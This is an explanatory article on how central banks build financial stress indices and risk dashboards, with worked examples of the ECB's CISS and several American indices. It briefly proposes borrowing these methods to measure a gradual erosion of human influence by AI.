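# Financial stress indices and risk dashboards in macroprudential supervision, and what they suggest for monitoring human influence

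## What do macroprudential supervisors watch, and with which instruments?

Macroprudential supervision is the oversight of the financial system as a whole, while ordinary bank supervision checks whether each bank has enough capital to survive its own losses. Macroprudential supervisors study what happens when many banks, funds and insurers hold similar assets, lose money on them in the same week and all try to sell. Checking firms one at a time can miss this risk, because each firm may look sound on its own books until that week.

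Macroprudential supervision falls mostly to central banks and to boards that bring several authorities together. In the European Union, the European Central Bank (ECB) and national authorities share it with the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), whose mandate, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, is to identify and mitigate systemic risks to the EU's financial stability. In the United States, the Federal Reserve Board, the regional Reserve Banks and the Office of Financial Research (OFR), a research body inside the Treasury, all publish measures of financial risk. Because none of these bodies can measure financial stability directly, they watch prices, debts and balance sheets, and summarise them in either a single number or a dashboard of many indicators.

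### Systemic risk

Macroprudential supervisors look for systemic risk. The definition behind the ECB's work comes from a 2000 survey by the economists Olivier de Bandt and Philipp Hartmann. As *CISS* (Holló, Kremer and Lo Duca, 2012) reports it, systemic risk is the risk that instability spreads so widely through the financial system that the system no longer works properly and economic growth and welfare suffer materially. The ECB's *The Concept of Systemic Risk* (2009) uses nearly the same wording, but adds that economists have no commonly accepted definition.

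The definition has two sides, which the ECB article labels "horizontal" and "vertical". The horizontal side is the spread of trouble within the financial system. A failed bank cannot repay the banks that lent to it. Investors under pressure sell assets at low prices, which reduces the value of other investors' holdings of the same assets and forces more sales. Banks that can no longer tell sound borrowers from unsound ones stop lending to both and hoard cash. The ECB article identifies this last mechanism as a powerful channel in the 2007–09 crisis.

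The vertical side is how finance and the rest of the economy affect each other. Firms and households that lose access to credit invest and spend less, their incomes fall, and their defaults cause new losses for lenders. By this definition, a stock-market crash is painful but not systemic if lenders survive and keep lending. According to the ECB article, the ideal measure of severity is the effect on consumption, investment and growth, or on welfare broadly. Statistics on these effects arrive late, which is one reason supervisors rely so heavily on financial data.

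Systemic trouble can start with one failure that spreads, a recession that hits many lenders at once, or the collapse of an imbalance that grew inside the system, such as a lending boom. The third route is what makes slow monitoring worthwhile. The ECB article reviews several reasons why such booms feed themselves. Investors who are unsure of their own judgement copy one another. Low interest rates weaken banks' incentive to screen borrowers. Rising house prices increase the value of borrowers' collateral, so they borrow more, and their purchases push prices up again. A small, unpredictable event is then enough to end the boom.

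### Vulnerability and stress

Household debt is the simplest example of a risk that builds over years and causes stress within days. Suppose a country's households owe 90 per cent of a year's disposable income, and ten years later they owe 140 per cent. Little looks wrong during that decade, because house prices rise, almost everyone pays on time and banks report small losses. Then unemployment jumps, or a large number of cheap fixed-rate loans come up for renewal at higher rates. According to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), households with heavy debts may have to cut their spending, which weakens the economy and causes losses for investors. The investors who hold the mortgages mark down everything that resembles a bad loan as soon as the news is out, without waiting for missed payments.

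Something close to this happened in August 2007, when the bank BNP Paribas stopped investors from withdrawing money from three funds that held securities backed by American subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit). Strains in the subprime market had been growing for some time. Holló and colleagues treat this as the point when a local problem became an open systemic crisis.

The high debt in this example is a vulnerability, a condition that builds up slowly and makes a later shock more damaging. Leverage, the use of borrowed money to hold more assets than one's own capital would pay for, is another. The turmoil that follows is financial stress, which is strain already present in markets and institutions. It shows up as volatility, sharp losses and wide risk spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay over safe ones). According to the OFR's working paper on its *Financial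 System Vulnerabilities Monitor*, high vulnerability indicates a risk of disruption later, while high stress indicates disruption now. In the paper's example, the investment bank Lehman Brothers was vulnerable because it relied on unstable funding, and the run on the firm in 2008 brought the stress.

A shock is an event that turns vulnerability into stress. The Federal Reserve considers shocks inherently hard to predict, so it focuses its monitoring on vulnerabilities, which it can follow as they grow or recede.

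Vulnerability and stress often move in opposite directions, so vulnerability is not simply a mild early stage of stress. Narrow spreads on corporate bonds count as calm in a stress measure because they show that investors are not currently frightened. The Federal Reserve's May 2026 report lists the same narrow spreads under asset valuations, as a possible sign that investors have become too willing to take risks, which is a concern for the future.

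The ESRB's annual report finds that household debt is still high in several EU countries and warns that credit risk from over-indebted households could rise quickly after a trigger. In the United States, by contrast, household debt relative to national output was below its historical median in November 2026, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese news report on the Federal Reserve's latest assessment.

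### Index, dashboard and heatmap

Financial stress is not directly observable, as the OFR's working paper *The OFR Financial Stress Index* points out, so analysts have to estimate it rather than count it as they count the unemployed. Crises are defined largely by people's states of mind and private information: uncertainty about what assets are worth, disagreement among investors, lenders who know less than their borrowers, and a sudden preference for assets that are safe or easy to sell. Analysts can see only the symptoms, such as volatile prices and wider spreads, and Holló and colleagues caution that these usually have other causes as well.

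There are also many symptoms to watch. The best known is the VIX, a measure of expected volatility in American share prices that newspapers call the "fear gauge", and every other market has its own measures. Chavleishvili and Kremer (2021), in *Measuring Systemic Financial Stress and its Risks for Growth*, argue that this abundance is a problem because an analyst who looks at dozens of separate measures will struggle to tell whether strain in one market is local or part of systemwide stress.

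One instrument is the composite index, a single number that analysts calculate from many indicators by a fixed rule. When the indicators are symptoms of stress, the result is a financial stress index. The ECB's Composite Indicator of Systemic Stress (CISS) runs from 0 to 1 and combines fifteen measures, giving more weight to strain that appears in several markets at once. The OFR publishes a daily index for global markets, calculated from 33 financial variables (OFR, 2023). Zero is the average level of stress, so a positive value means more strain than usual. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago publishes a weekly index of financial conditions that draws on as many as 100 series. Stress indices of this kind are coincident indicators, meaning that they describe current stress and do not forecast it.

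A risk dashboard shows a set of indicators side by side without combining them into an overall score, so readers have to weigh them themselves. The ESRB has published one for years and released the 56th issue in July 2026. On the cover, the ESRB (2026) states that the dashboard is not an early-warning system and that users may not draw mechanical inferences from it. This restriction makes sense if the dashboard is meant for discussion among experts, who know why a ratio has moved and whether the move matters.

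A heatmap falls between these two. It colours each indicator according to how unusual or dangerous its level is, so a reader can scan dozens of series at a glance. The OFR's *Financial System Vulnerabilities Monitor* was a heatmap of 58 indicators in six categories, including credit, funding and contagion. The OFR meant it to flag matters that deserved investigation and kept its conclusions for its written reports. Unlike a plain chart, a heatmap requires somebody to set the level at which orange becomes red. Colours can also represent judgements rather than indicator levels, as in the ESRB's annual report, which marks its main risks in red, orange and yellow according to how severe the board judges them to be.

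Supervisors publish much of their assessment as prose. The Federal Reserve Board reports twice a year on four categories of vulnerability: asset valuations, borrowing by businesses and households, leverage in the financial sector, and funding risks. In May 2026 it described valuation pressures as elevated, vulnerabilities from financial leverage as notable, and both borrowing vulnerabilities and funding risks as moderate, but gave no overall rating. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) covers similar topics for the euro area by sector, including households, firms, banks, investment funds and insurers.

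### Why the crisis of 2008 multiplied them

Stress indices are slightly older than the 2008 financial crisis. Holló and colleagues trace the method to a 2006 paper by Mark Illing and Ying Liu, who combined eleven market variables into a daily index for Canada. To choose among several versions, they asked policymakers and staff at the Bank of Canada which past episodes had been crises, and kept the version that best matched their answers. Few central banks had anything similar when Lehman failed in September 2008.

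The crisis changed that partly because of how it unfolded. It came in bursts with partial recoveries between them, and it spread from American mortgages to banks worldwide and then to European government debt. Existing lists of historical crises classified whole years as "crisis" or "no crisis", which was too coarse for officials who had to decide within days whether conditions were getting better or worse. Daily and weekly market data let them track conditions as they changed. Holló and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the crisis had created a demand for analysis that "spurred" the development of stress indices.

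The Dodd-Frank Act, the American reform of 2010, created the OFR. *The OFR Financial Stress Index* (2019), the journal version of the working paper, cites the act's mandate for measures of this kind. It also explains that the OFR's vulnerabilities monitor was meant to give advance warning, while the stress index was meant to measure stress as it occurred. The EU set up the ESRB, also in 2010. In 2021, Chavleishvili and Kremer listed thirteen authorities that had modelled their stress indices on the CISS, including the Bank of England and the central banks of China and Jamaica.

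Displays of vulnerabilities also multiplied, though with less agreement on how to build them. In *Mapping Heat In The U.S. Financial System*, Aikman, Kiley and colleagues (2015) at the Federal Reserve Board used an algorithm to process 44 indicators, as a complement to the more judgement-based approach of most official bodies. The OFR discontinued its heatmap after the last quarter of 2019 but still publishes its stress index daily.

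### Four combinations

A supervisor has to decide whether to measure stress or vulnerability, and whether to publish one number or many indicators. Supervisors usually put stress into an index and vulnerabilities into a dashboard or heatmap, but they have tried all four combinations.

| | One number | Many indicators |
|---|---|---|
| **Stress** | The ECB's CISS | The interbank and volatility charts in the ESRB dashboard |
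| **Vulnerability** | The New York Fed's Fire-Sale Vulnerability Index | The OFR's heatmap of 58 indicators, until 2019 |

The usual pairing of a single index for stress with a dashboard for vulnerabilities has a plausible rationale. In a severe crisis most markets show strain together, so a single number loses little information. Vulnerabilities grow at different speeds and in different places, so an average can hide the one that matters. If the Federal Reserve had merged its four assessments of May 2026 into one, the result would have been something like "moderate to elevated", which would not have shown that hedge funds were borrowing close to record amounts.

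The Fire-Sale Vulnerability Index avoids this difficulty by covering a single mechanism, the damage that banks could do to one another through forced sales at depressed prices. According to Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the index breaks down into the size of the banking system, its leverage and its "connectedness", which reflects how similar the banks are. This breakdown shows why the index moved. Leverage drove most of its rise in 2022 and most of the decline that followed.

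The remaining cell, stress in many indicators, is the easiest to overlook because no authority advertises a "stress dashboard". But the ESRB dashboard has separate panels for the spread on loans between banks and for the volatility of exchange rates and interest rates, which are all common symptoms of stress. It also shows household debt relative to income, a standard example of a vulnerability. Its first chart is the CISS, so a dashboard can contain an index, and readers can start with that single number and then look at the indicators behind it.

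The hypothesis of gradual disempowerment holds that AI systems could erode human influence step by step. Human influence here means people's capacity to steer the economy, culture and the state and to reverse decisions. If the loss came this way, it would be hard to measure, because it could build for years while daily life gave few signs of trouble. Financial supervisors have worked on a similar problem since 2008, in public and with a record of errors to learn from. Their practice is a reasonable place to look for methods, although any lesson for human influence remains an inference from finance.

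## How does the ECB turn fifteen market indicators into one stress number?

Holló and colleagues designed the CISS to reflect both parts of the definition of systemic risk. It uses correlations between markets to represent the spread of trouble within finance, and it weights each market by how strongly its troubles had affected industrial production. Each week, the calculation converts 15 market series into ranks, averages the ranks within each of five markets, and combines the five averages into the index using those weights and correlations.

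### Fifteen indicators from five markets

The index covers the money market (where banks and firms borrow for short periods), the bond market, the equity market, financial intermediaries such as banks and insurers, and the foreign exchange market. These five segments carry the main flows of money from savers to borrowers. Holló and colleagues argue that if stress disrupts all five at once, the economy presumably has no major source of finance that still works normally.

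| Segment | Weight | The three indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Money market | 19% | Volatility of the three-month interbank rate; spread between that rate and French Treasury bills; banks' overnight borrowing from the central bank's lending facility |
| Bond market | 22% | Volatility of German ten-year government bonds; spread between corporate and government bonds; spread between ten-year interest rate swaps and government bonds |
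| Equity market | 14% | Volatility of non-financial shares; their loss from the two-year peak; the correlation between shares and government bonds |
| Financial intermediaries | 25% | Volatility of bank shares beyond that of the whole market; spread between financial and non-financial corporate bonds; loss of financial shares from the two-year peak, combined with their low price relative to book value |
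| Foreign exchange market | 20% | Volatility of the euro against the dollar, the yen and the pound |

Volatility, a symptom of investors' uncertainty, appears in every segment. The loss from the two-year peak is the fraction by which the share index has fallen below its highest value in the past two years, so a fall from 100 to 70 counts as 0.30. The correlation between shares and bonds is meant to detect a flight to safety, when frightened investors sell shares and buy government bonds, and the two prices move in opposite directions. The indicator is how far the four-week correlation is below the four-year one, or zero if it is not below.

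Many other series would have been plausible, and Holló and colleagues call the selection "greatly arbitrary". They required each series to describe a whole market or a benchmark asset, be available within a day, and cover several episodes of stress. Ideally, the three series in a segment would agree completely only when stress was extreme. These rules favour market prices, and banks' overnight borrowing from the central bank is the clearest exception. However much it matters in a crisis, the index leaves out anything without a frequent public record, such as the terms on which a bank lends to small firms.

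### Ranks instead of scores

The raw series come in different units. A spread is in percentage points, a share loss is a fraction, and a volatility is an average of daily changes. The usual way to make them comparable is to standardise each series by subtracting its average from each value and dividing the result by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values scatter. The resulting z-score is the number of standard deviations the current value lies above or below the average.

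Holló and colleagues instead replaced each value with its rank in the series' own history. If a spread has 1,000 weekly observations and 900 of them are no higher than the current one, the transformed value is 900/1,000, or 0.9. A new high gets 1.0, and tied values share the average of their ranks. From January 2002, they ranked each week's value only against the data available up to that week, so the index has the value an official could have calculated at the time. At the start of 2002, the longest series had 1,149 weekly observations and the shortest had 157.

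The ECB uses ranks because financial crises distort averages and standard deviations. For example, a hypothetical spread averages 20 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) over 200 weeks, with a standard deviation of 10. In one bad week it reaches 50, which gives a z-score of 3 and looks alarming. A crisis then holds the spread at 150 for fifty weeks. Over the longer sample, the average is 46 and the standard deviation is about 53, so the same bad week has a z-score of less than 0.1 and no longer looks unusual.

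Holló and colleagues use the term "event reclassification" for when later data change how an earlier episode is classified. This undermines comparisons between crises and makes any fixed threshold meaningless, because the readings on either side of it keep moving. Ranks reduce reclassification but don't eliminate it. If the bad week in the example ranked 198th out of 200, its value was 0.99. After the fifty crisis weeks are added, its value falls to 198/250, or 0.79, which is clearly lower but still high.

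Chavleishvili and Kremer show the same effect with real data in their 2021 preprint. They transformed an American money-market spread from 2002 to 2011 by both methods, first with the data available at each date and then with the full ten years. The real-time z-scores peaked several times before the global financial crisis. Most of those peaks almost vanished once the crisis years entered the average and the standard deviation, while the ranks changed much less.

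Holló and colleagues tested the robustness of the finished index by comparing a real-time version with one that ranks every week against the whole sample. For this test, they extended the data back to 1987 and started the real-time ranking in 1990. Up to June 2011, the two versions differed by 0.015 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the largest gap was 0.076, in February 2008. These differences are small for a period that includes the Lehman failure, and they support the claim that past readings keep their meaning.

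Ranking discards the distances between values. If the previous record for a spread was 100 basis points, a jump to 110 and a jump to 400 both give 1.0. The index can therefore distinguish a very bad week from a catastrophic one only by how many indicators are near their records and how closely they move together.

The transformation also hides the pace of a steady trend. An indicator that rose every week for ten years would stand at 1.0 throughout, however fast it rose, because each value would be a new record. This hardly affects the CISS, because market volatility and risk spreads rise and fall within a fairly stable range. By inference, it would be a problem when measuring a steady erosion of human influence, where one would want to know the pace of change.

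### Segment averages and their weights

The three ranks in each segment count equally, so values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in the bond market give a segment average of 0.8. Holló and colleagues concede that this fits poorly with the rest of their method, because a plain average treats the three indicators as if they were perfectly correlated, although they chose the indicators to convey different information. They defend the average on practical grounds, arguing that correlation weights at both levels would smooth the index too much and that a segment may have only one or two usable series in countries with less data.

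The weights of the five segments come from estimates of how stress in each one affects industrial production in the euro area. The first set of estimates uses vector autoregressions, each of which predicts industrial production and one segment average from the recent past of both. Holló and colleagues added up production's response over the 24 months after a shock of standard size to the segment, then weighted each segment by its share of the five segments' total response. They did this in four variants, with different starting years and different ways of expressing production.

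An autoregression of this kind estimates the average effect of stress, but crises are far from average, so they also ran quantile regressions, which estimate how stress relates to a chosen part of the range of outcomes. They used the 5th to the 30th percentile of production, which covers the weak months. They found almost no relationship between stress and production around the middle of the range, and the largest estimated damage at the bottom. These regressions supplied four more sets of weights.

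The weights in the table above are the rounded averages of all eight sets. Financial intermediaries have the largest weight and equities the smallest. The weights stay fixed over time, on the assumption that the structure of the euro area's financial system did not change dramatically in the years studied. The choice among the eight sets made little difference to the finished index.

### The formula

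The last step borrows from portfolio theory, the branch of finance that calculates the risk of a collection of assets. Suppose an investor puts half of her money into each of two shares, and each share has a volatility of 20 per cent. If the two always move together, the portfolio's volatility is also 20 per cent. If they are uncorrelated, losses on one often coincide with gains on the other, and the volatility is only about 14 per cent. Holló and colleagues treat the five segments as the assets and their stress levels as the volatilities:

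CISS = (w ∘ s) C (w ∘ s)′

Here s is the row of five segment averages and w the row of five weights. The symbol ∘ multiplies each average by its own weight, and the prime turns the row into a column. C is a table with five rows and five columns that holds the current correlation between every two segments. Written out, the formula multiplies the weighted levels of two segments by their correlation, does this for all 25 combinations, including each segment with itself, and adds up the results:

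CISS = Σᵢ Σⱼ (wᵢsᵢ)(wⱼsⱼ)ρᵢⱼ

The correlations ρ change from week to week. To update them, the calculation keeps 93 per cent of last week's covariance between two segments and adds 7 per cent of the newest observation:

new covariance = 0.93 × old covariance + 0.07 × (sᵢ − 0.5)(sⱼ − 0.5)

It updates each segment's variance in the same way, and divides the covariance by the two standard deviations to get the correlation. With a decay factor of 0.93, which is close to the average that Holló and colleagues estimated from the data, an observation loses half its influence in about nine and a half weeks. They also tried 0.89, which made the swings wider, and 0.97, which dampened them, but the broad pattern of stressful and calm periods stayed the same.

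Because the calculation subtracts 0.5, the midpoint of the ranks, two segments are positively correlated when they have recently been on the same side of their historical midpoints, and negatively correlated when one has been high while the other was low.

### Three worked cases

Suppose all five segments stand at 0.8 and every correlation is 1. The weighted levels then add up to 0.8, and the index is 0.8², or 0.64.

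Now keep the levels at 0.8 and lower the correlations between segments to 0.2. Each segment still correlates perfectly with itself, so those five products count in full, and their share of the total is the sum of the squared weights, 0.2066. The products of different segments make up the remaining 0.7934 and count at one fifth:

0.64 × (0.2066 + 0.2 × 0.7934) ≈ 0.23

In the last case, the foreign exchange market is at its record high of 1.0, the other four segments are at a quiet 0.3, and the correlations are again 0.2. The weighted level of foreign exchange is 0.20, and those of the other four segments add up to 0.24. The squares of the five weighted levels sum to 0.055, and the products of levels from different segments sum to 0.139. The index is therefore 0.055 + 0.2 × 0.139 ≈ 0.08.

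A simple weighted average would be 0.80 in both cases of broad stress, so it would not distinguish them. It would be 0.44 in the currency case, more than half the value for a general crisis. The CISS reading for the currency turmoil is about an eighth of the reading for a fully correlated crisis. Part of this contrast comes from squaring, which lowers all middling values. Five segments at their historical midpoints with correlations of 1 give only 0.25, so the index is not a percentage of the worst possible stress.

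The index scores widespread stress higher than concentrated stress only because of the correlations. With the correlations fixed at 0.2 and the average of 0.44 spread evenly over all five segments, the index is 0.07, slightly less than when the stress is concentrated in foreign exchange. The index rises in a general crisis because stress has been high across the markets at the same time for long enough to push the correlations up.

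Duration therefore matters even if market levels do not move. The last column of the table shows the result for each case if all segments stay at the same level for ten weeks. The calculation starts every variance at one twelfth, the variance of a series spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Segment levels | Starting correlations | CISS at the start | CISS after ten weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
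| All at 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Foreign exchange at 1.0, the rest at 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

When all five markets remain at 0.8, the index almost doubles, because each further week above the midpoint raises their estimated correlations. A currency crisis that stays confined to the currency market fades from the index, because foreign exchange is above its midpoint while the other markets are below theirs. Its correlations with them turn negative, and the formula subtracts the corresponding products. The numbers are only illustrative, since real markets never stay at the same level for ten weeks, but the tendency is built into the formula. It is defensible if the aim is to measure systemic stress alone. A supervisor who also wants to detect a severe problem in one market has to look at the five segments separately, and Holló and colleagues recommend breaking the index down into segment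 contributions and a correlation effect for regular monitoring.

High correlations do not raise the index much by themselves. Chavleishvili and Kremer show that in the United States on 31 January 2007, the correlations between indicators were mostly between 0.8 and 1, but most indicators were in the lowest tenth or third of their historical ranges. The index multiplies each correlation by the levels of the two indicators, so these low levels kept it low. By 10 October 2008, the correlations were similarly high, but nearly every indicator was close to its record high. The economist Danielsson, in *The ECB Systemic Risk Indicator*, criticizes this pattern, saying the readings are too low before a crisis and too high after it. This is an objection to using a coincident indicator as a forecast.

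When all correlations are 1, the CISS equals the square of the weighted average of the segment levels, which is the highest value it can take for those levels. Chavleishvili and Kremer call the gap between this maximum and the actual CISS the correlation discount. The discount was almost zero in the global financial crisis but large during the technology-share boom and bust around 2000, when stress was considerable but mostly confined to particular markets.

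### What the designers had to decide for themselves

No economic theory determines which series to use, how to transform them or how to weight them. Holló and colleagues write that building such an index, including their own, involves "many arbitrary and subjective choices". They would have preferred to derive the design from a model of the financial system that defines systemic risk exactly, but the concept is too fuzzy and the system too complex.

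They add a statistical difficulty that is at least as serious. Someone building an index can vary dozens of things, but the data contain only a handful of crises to test the result against. Many different designs will fit those crises about equally well, so it is hard to establish that an index is good, or better than another. Their robustness checks show only that, given the 15 series and the formula, the readings barely depend on the decay factor, the exact weights or the end date of the sample.

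For the same reason, Holló and colleagues are wary of formally scoring the index against a list of known crises. Compiling such a list requires already knowing what the index is meant to find, including the week each crisis ended, and the list favours dramatic events over stress that builds up from many small pieces of bad news. They preferred to check whether the peaks of the index have a plausible historical explanation. This is reasonable but lenient, since it is usually easy to find some bad news near a peak.

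### The daily version

The ECB now publishes a revised index, the "New CISS", every day. *CISS of death* (Chavleishvili and Kremer, 2025, *Review of Finance*) describes the index and defines systemic stress as a state in which a representative set of indicators is extremely high and strongly interdependent at the same time. To capture both properties, the daily index multiplies the ranks of each pair of indicators by each other and by the pair's current rank correlation, then averages the results over all pairs.

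The main structural change is that the daily version drops the segment averages. It uses a 15-by-15 correlation table with 105 distinct pairs of indicators, instead of the weekly 2012 version's five-by-five table with ten pairs of segments. This removes the awkward assumption that the indicators within a segment are perfectly correlated. It also changes the scale. With all 15 indicators at 0.8 and all correlations between them at 0.2, the daily formula gives 0.16, compared with 0.23 in the weekly one. Readings from the two versions are therefore not directly comparable, and a threshold estimated for the weekly index cannot be applied unchanged to the daily one.

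The weights have changed too, and each indicator now counts for one fifteenth. In their 2021 preprint, Chavleishvili and Kremer explain that people often perceived the earlier, estimated weights as arbitrary. Equal weights are easier to defend in public, but they still involve judgement, because a market's weight now depends on how many indicators are chosen for it. The preprint's list for the euro area has two money-market series, four bond-market series and three for each of the other segments. That gives the money market 13 per cent of the total weight, down from 19, and bonds 27 per cent, up from 22. Equities rise from 14 to 20 per cent. These shares also depend on how the series are classified. The yield spread on financial companies' bonds is now counted under the bond market, whereas the 2012 version counted a similar spread under intermediaries.

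The euro area index also no longer uses banks' borrowing from the central bank or the correlation between shares and bonds, and the ratio of book value to share price is now a separate indicator. These changes bring the index closer to its American counterpart. The daily data now begin in 1980 for the euro area and in 1973 for the United States.

The daily index also reacts much faster. The preprint sets the decay factor at 0.85 per trading day, so an observation loses half its influence in a little over four days. The climb in correlations that took ten weeks in the table above would take about a week of trading. Chavleishvili and Kremer chose the value as a compromise between keeping the correlations fairly smooth in normal times and allowing abrupt shifts in a crisis. March 2020 was a suitable test. On 28 February the American indicators were mixed and mostly benign. By 31 March, after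 the Covid-19 shock, all except the book-to-price ratio of non-financial companies were near the top of their historical ranges.

The ECB's data description, *Composite indicator of systemic stress (CISS)*, lists daily versions for the euro area, the United States, the United Kingdom and China. The Chinese version uses 16 indicators and is updated weekly. The older euro area series appears to have lapsed, because at the end of December 2025 the ECB listed its last update as 8 May 2025, while the daily series was current.

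### A test for abnormal stress

The daily version includes a test for whether a reading is abnormally high. The test uses a bootstrap, which draws repeatedly from existing data to estimate how much a statistic varies by chance. For the American index, Chavleishvili and Kremer chose a period that they judged to be normal, from January 1992 to December 2006. On each day of that period, the index is the average of 225 numbers, each the product of two ranks and a correlation. They calculated how far each product lay from the average, drew at random from these deviations, and used the draws to simulate many values of the index for that day. The critical level is the average, over all days, of the value that only 1 per cent of each day's simulations exceed.

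The threshold came out at 0.123, and above it one can reject the hypothesis of low stress at the 1 per cent significance level. At the 10 per cent level the threshold is 0.111, so the choice of significance level makes little difference. Exceeding the threshold means that markets are not in their normal state, but not necessarily that the economy will suffer. Holló and colleagues estimated a level for economic damage, 0.3233, using the weekly euro area index.

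The procedure calculates the threshold instead of setting it by eye, but two of its assumptions are questionable. It treats the deviations as independent, although two products that share an indicator will usually move together. That probably makes the simulated values vary too little and the threshold too low. The choice of 1992 to 2006 as the normal years raises the threshold, because that period includes the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Chavleishvili and Kremer themselves list both among the well-known stress events behind the index's peaks. Without those months, more days would count as abnormal.

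## How do the American stress indices differ, and does the method matter?

The CISS uses the correlations between its indicators to detect widespread stress. Most American indices use correlations to decide how much weight each indicator should have. The Federal Reserve Banks of St. Louis, Kansas City and Chicago publish indices of this kind, and so does the OFR, which is part of the Treasury. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland weighted its index by credit flows instead, but found errors in the index in 2016 and withdrew it.

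### Principal components analysis

Principal components analysis finds the weights that best summarise how a group of series move together. The analyst converts every series to z-scores, then finds the weighted sum that varies most over time, which is called the first principal component. The squared weights must add up to one, because otherwise she could raise the variance just by making every weight larger. A series that moves with many others gets a large weight because it reinforces their swings, while one that moves independently gets a small weight.

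Suppose an index combines two credit spreads that have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and a currency measure that has a correlation of 0.2 with each spread. The method gives each spread a weight of 0.67 and the currency measure a weight of 0.30, and the component captures 63 per cent of the total variation in the three series. If all three pairs had the same positive correlation, the weights would be equal, and the component would rise and fall exactly like a simple average.

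The calculation picks up common movement whatever its cause. The St. Louis Fed's *National Economic Trends* (2010) openly assumes that this movement represents financial stress, an assumption that turned out to be the weak point of the bank's first index.

### Four versions of the St. Louis index

At its launch in 2010, the St. Louis Fed's index combined 18 weekly series: seven interest rates, six yield spreads and five other indicators, including the VIX. The data ran from the end of 1993 to December 2009. The index is the weighted sum of these series. Its average is zero, and the St. Louis Fed scaled the weights to give it a standard deviation of 1. The index explained 44.3 per cent of the variation in the 18 series.

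A rise of one standard deviation in the VIX added 0.11 to the index. The federal funds rate, the overnight rate that the Federal Reserve steers, had a weight of −0.083, so an unusually low rate counted as a sign of stress. The published weight of −0.116 on the spread between high-yield and Treasury bonds looks like a misprint. The high-yield bond yield has a positive weight and the Treasury yield a negative one, so the spread must have a positive weight too, unless the bank subtracted the high-yield bond yield from the Treasury yield.

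The St. Louis Fed first revised its index in March 2020. The index had been below zero, indicating below-average stress, since mid-2010. It stayed there even in August 2011, when the Dow Jones share index lost nearly 2,000 points in two weeks after the rating agency Standard and Poor's downgraded American government debt. The FRED Blog's *The St. Louis Fed's Financial Stress Index, Version 2.0* attributes the low readings to a gradual fall in interest rates and rise in share prices over the whole period, which biased a calculation that used their levels. For example, a risky bond's yield can jump in a panic and still be below its average for the 1990s.

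Version 2 therefore used daily changes in interest rates and share prices instead of their levels. For the week ending 20 March 2020, as the pandemic hit markets, the old version stood at −0.1 and the new one at about 5.8. Both versions applied principal component analysis to measures of the same markets, so almost all of the difference came from how the bank prepared the data.

The next revision came because LIBOR, the London interbank offered rate, was ending. Two of the 18 series were spreads that used this rate, an average of what large banks charged one another for short loans without collateral. Regulators had lost confidence in LIBOR, and Randal Quarles, then a Federal Reserve governor, said it had become an "arbitrary and sometimes self-interested announcement" by banks. In January 2022, the FRED Blog (2022) announced version 3, which replaced LIBOR with the average over the past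 90 days of SOFR, the rate on overnight loans secured with Treasury bonds. Because SOFR began only in 2018, the St. Louis Fed estimated earlier values by regressing the new spreads on the old ones.

The bank reported a correlation of about 0.99 between versions 2 and 3 and was confident that the new version would be reliable. But a high correlation was almost guaranteed, because 16 of the inputs had not changed and, for the first 24 of the 28 years, the other two were rescaled versions of the LIBOR spreads they replaced.

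The weakness of version 3 showed within weeks, when the Federal Reserve signalled that it would raise interest rates. Suppose the overnight rate has been 0.1 per cent for 90 days and investors expect it to average 1 per cent over the next 90. A three-month Treasury bill might then yield 0.9 per cent. The spread between the backward-looking average and the bill is −0.8 percentage points, which looks like extraordinary trust in borrowers. With a forward-looking rate of 1 per cent, the spread is 0.1 points.

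Users asked the St. Louis Fed why its index showed so little stress while others were rising. In May 2022, *What Are Financial Market Stress Indexes Showing?* (Kliesen, McCracken and colleagues, 2022) gave the index's new interest rate as the apparent reason. Version 4, which uses forward-looking SOFR, followed in November. Its correlation with version 3 was 0.993 up to the end of January 2022 and 0.526 after that, according to the FRED Blog's *The St. Louis Fed's Financial Stress Index, version 4*.

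Past values of the index can change even without a new version, because each additional week alters the averages, standard deviations and weights. Another post on the FRED Blog compares ten vintages of the original index. Stress in 1996 was below normal in the March 2010 vintage but above normal in more recent ones, although no market prices had been revised. The CISS uses ranks because of this problem, known as event reclassification.

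### The other four designs

The Kansas City index is monthly and combines 11 variables using principal components. Several of them concern banks, including how far the returns on individual bank shares differ from one another. The Kansas City Fed publishes each variable's contribution. In November 2025 the index fell by 0.19, and the Fed attributed 0.17 of that to smaller differences between returns on bank shares. According to FRED's *Kansas City Financial Stress Index (KCFSI)*, the Kansas City Fed switched to another index of bank shares in 2021 and filled gaps in its history with predicted values.

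The Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index is much larger, with up to 100 series on risk, liquidity and leverage. Some are weekly, others monthly or quarterly, and they start decades apart. Ordinary principal components analysis needs a complete table, so the Chicago Fed uses a dynamic factor model. Chavleishvili and Kremer give a simplified version with two equations:

xᵢₜ = γᵢfₜ + vᵢₜ

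fₜ = φfₜ₋₁ + wₜ

In the first equation, each indicator x in week t equals the hidden common factor f times the indicator's own sensitivity γ, plus a part v specific to that indicator. In the second, the factor depends on its value in the previous week and a new disturbance w. The Kalman filter predicts the factor from its past and corrects the prediction with whatever data have arrived, so a missing series does not stop the calculation.

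The Chicago Fed also had to replace LIBOR. A list of its indicators that Global Macro Monitor (2022) reproduced in August shows LIBOR joined to CME Term SOFR, a forward-looking rate, so the index avoided the problem in the St. Louis Fed's index. The Chicago index is narrower than its number of series suggests. In *The simpler, the better*, Arrigoni, Bobasu and Venditti (2021) correlated each series with the finished index from 2005 to 2020 and found that credit spreads dominated, while measures of banks' lending standards contributed almost nothing.

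The OFR's 33 indicators cover the United States, other advanced economies and emerging markets. According to *The OFR Financial Stress Index*, an indicator needs about two years of daily data to qualify. If the correlation between two indicators stays above 0.8 in both crisis and calm, the OFR normally drops one because it would add little. The index has a single common factor, and its daily value is the sum of each indicator's standardized value multiplied by its weight. On 31 December 2018, for example, the VIX was 0.79 standard deviations above its average and had a weight of 0.254, so it contributed 0.201 to the index's total of 0.268. The volatility group subtracted 0.326 overall because other volatility measures were low.

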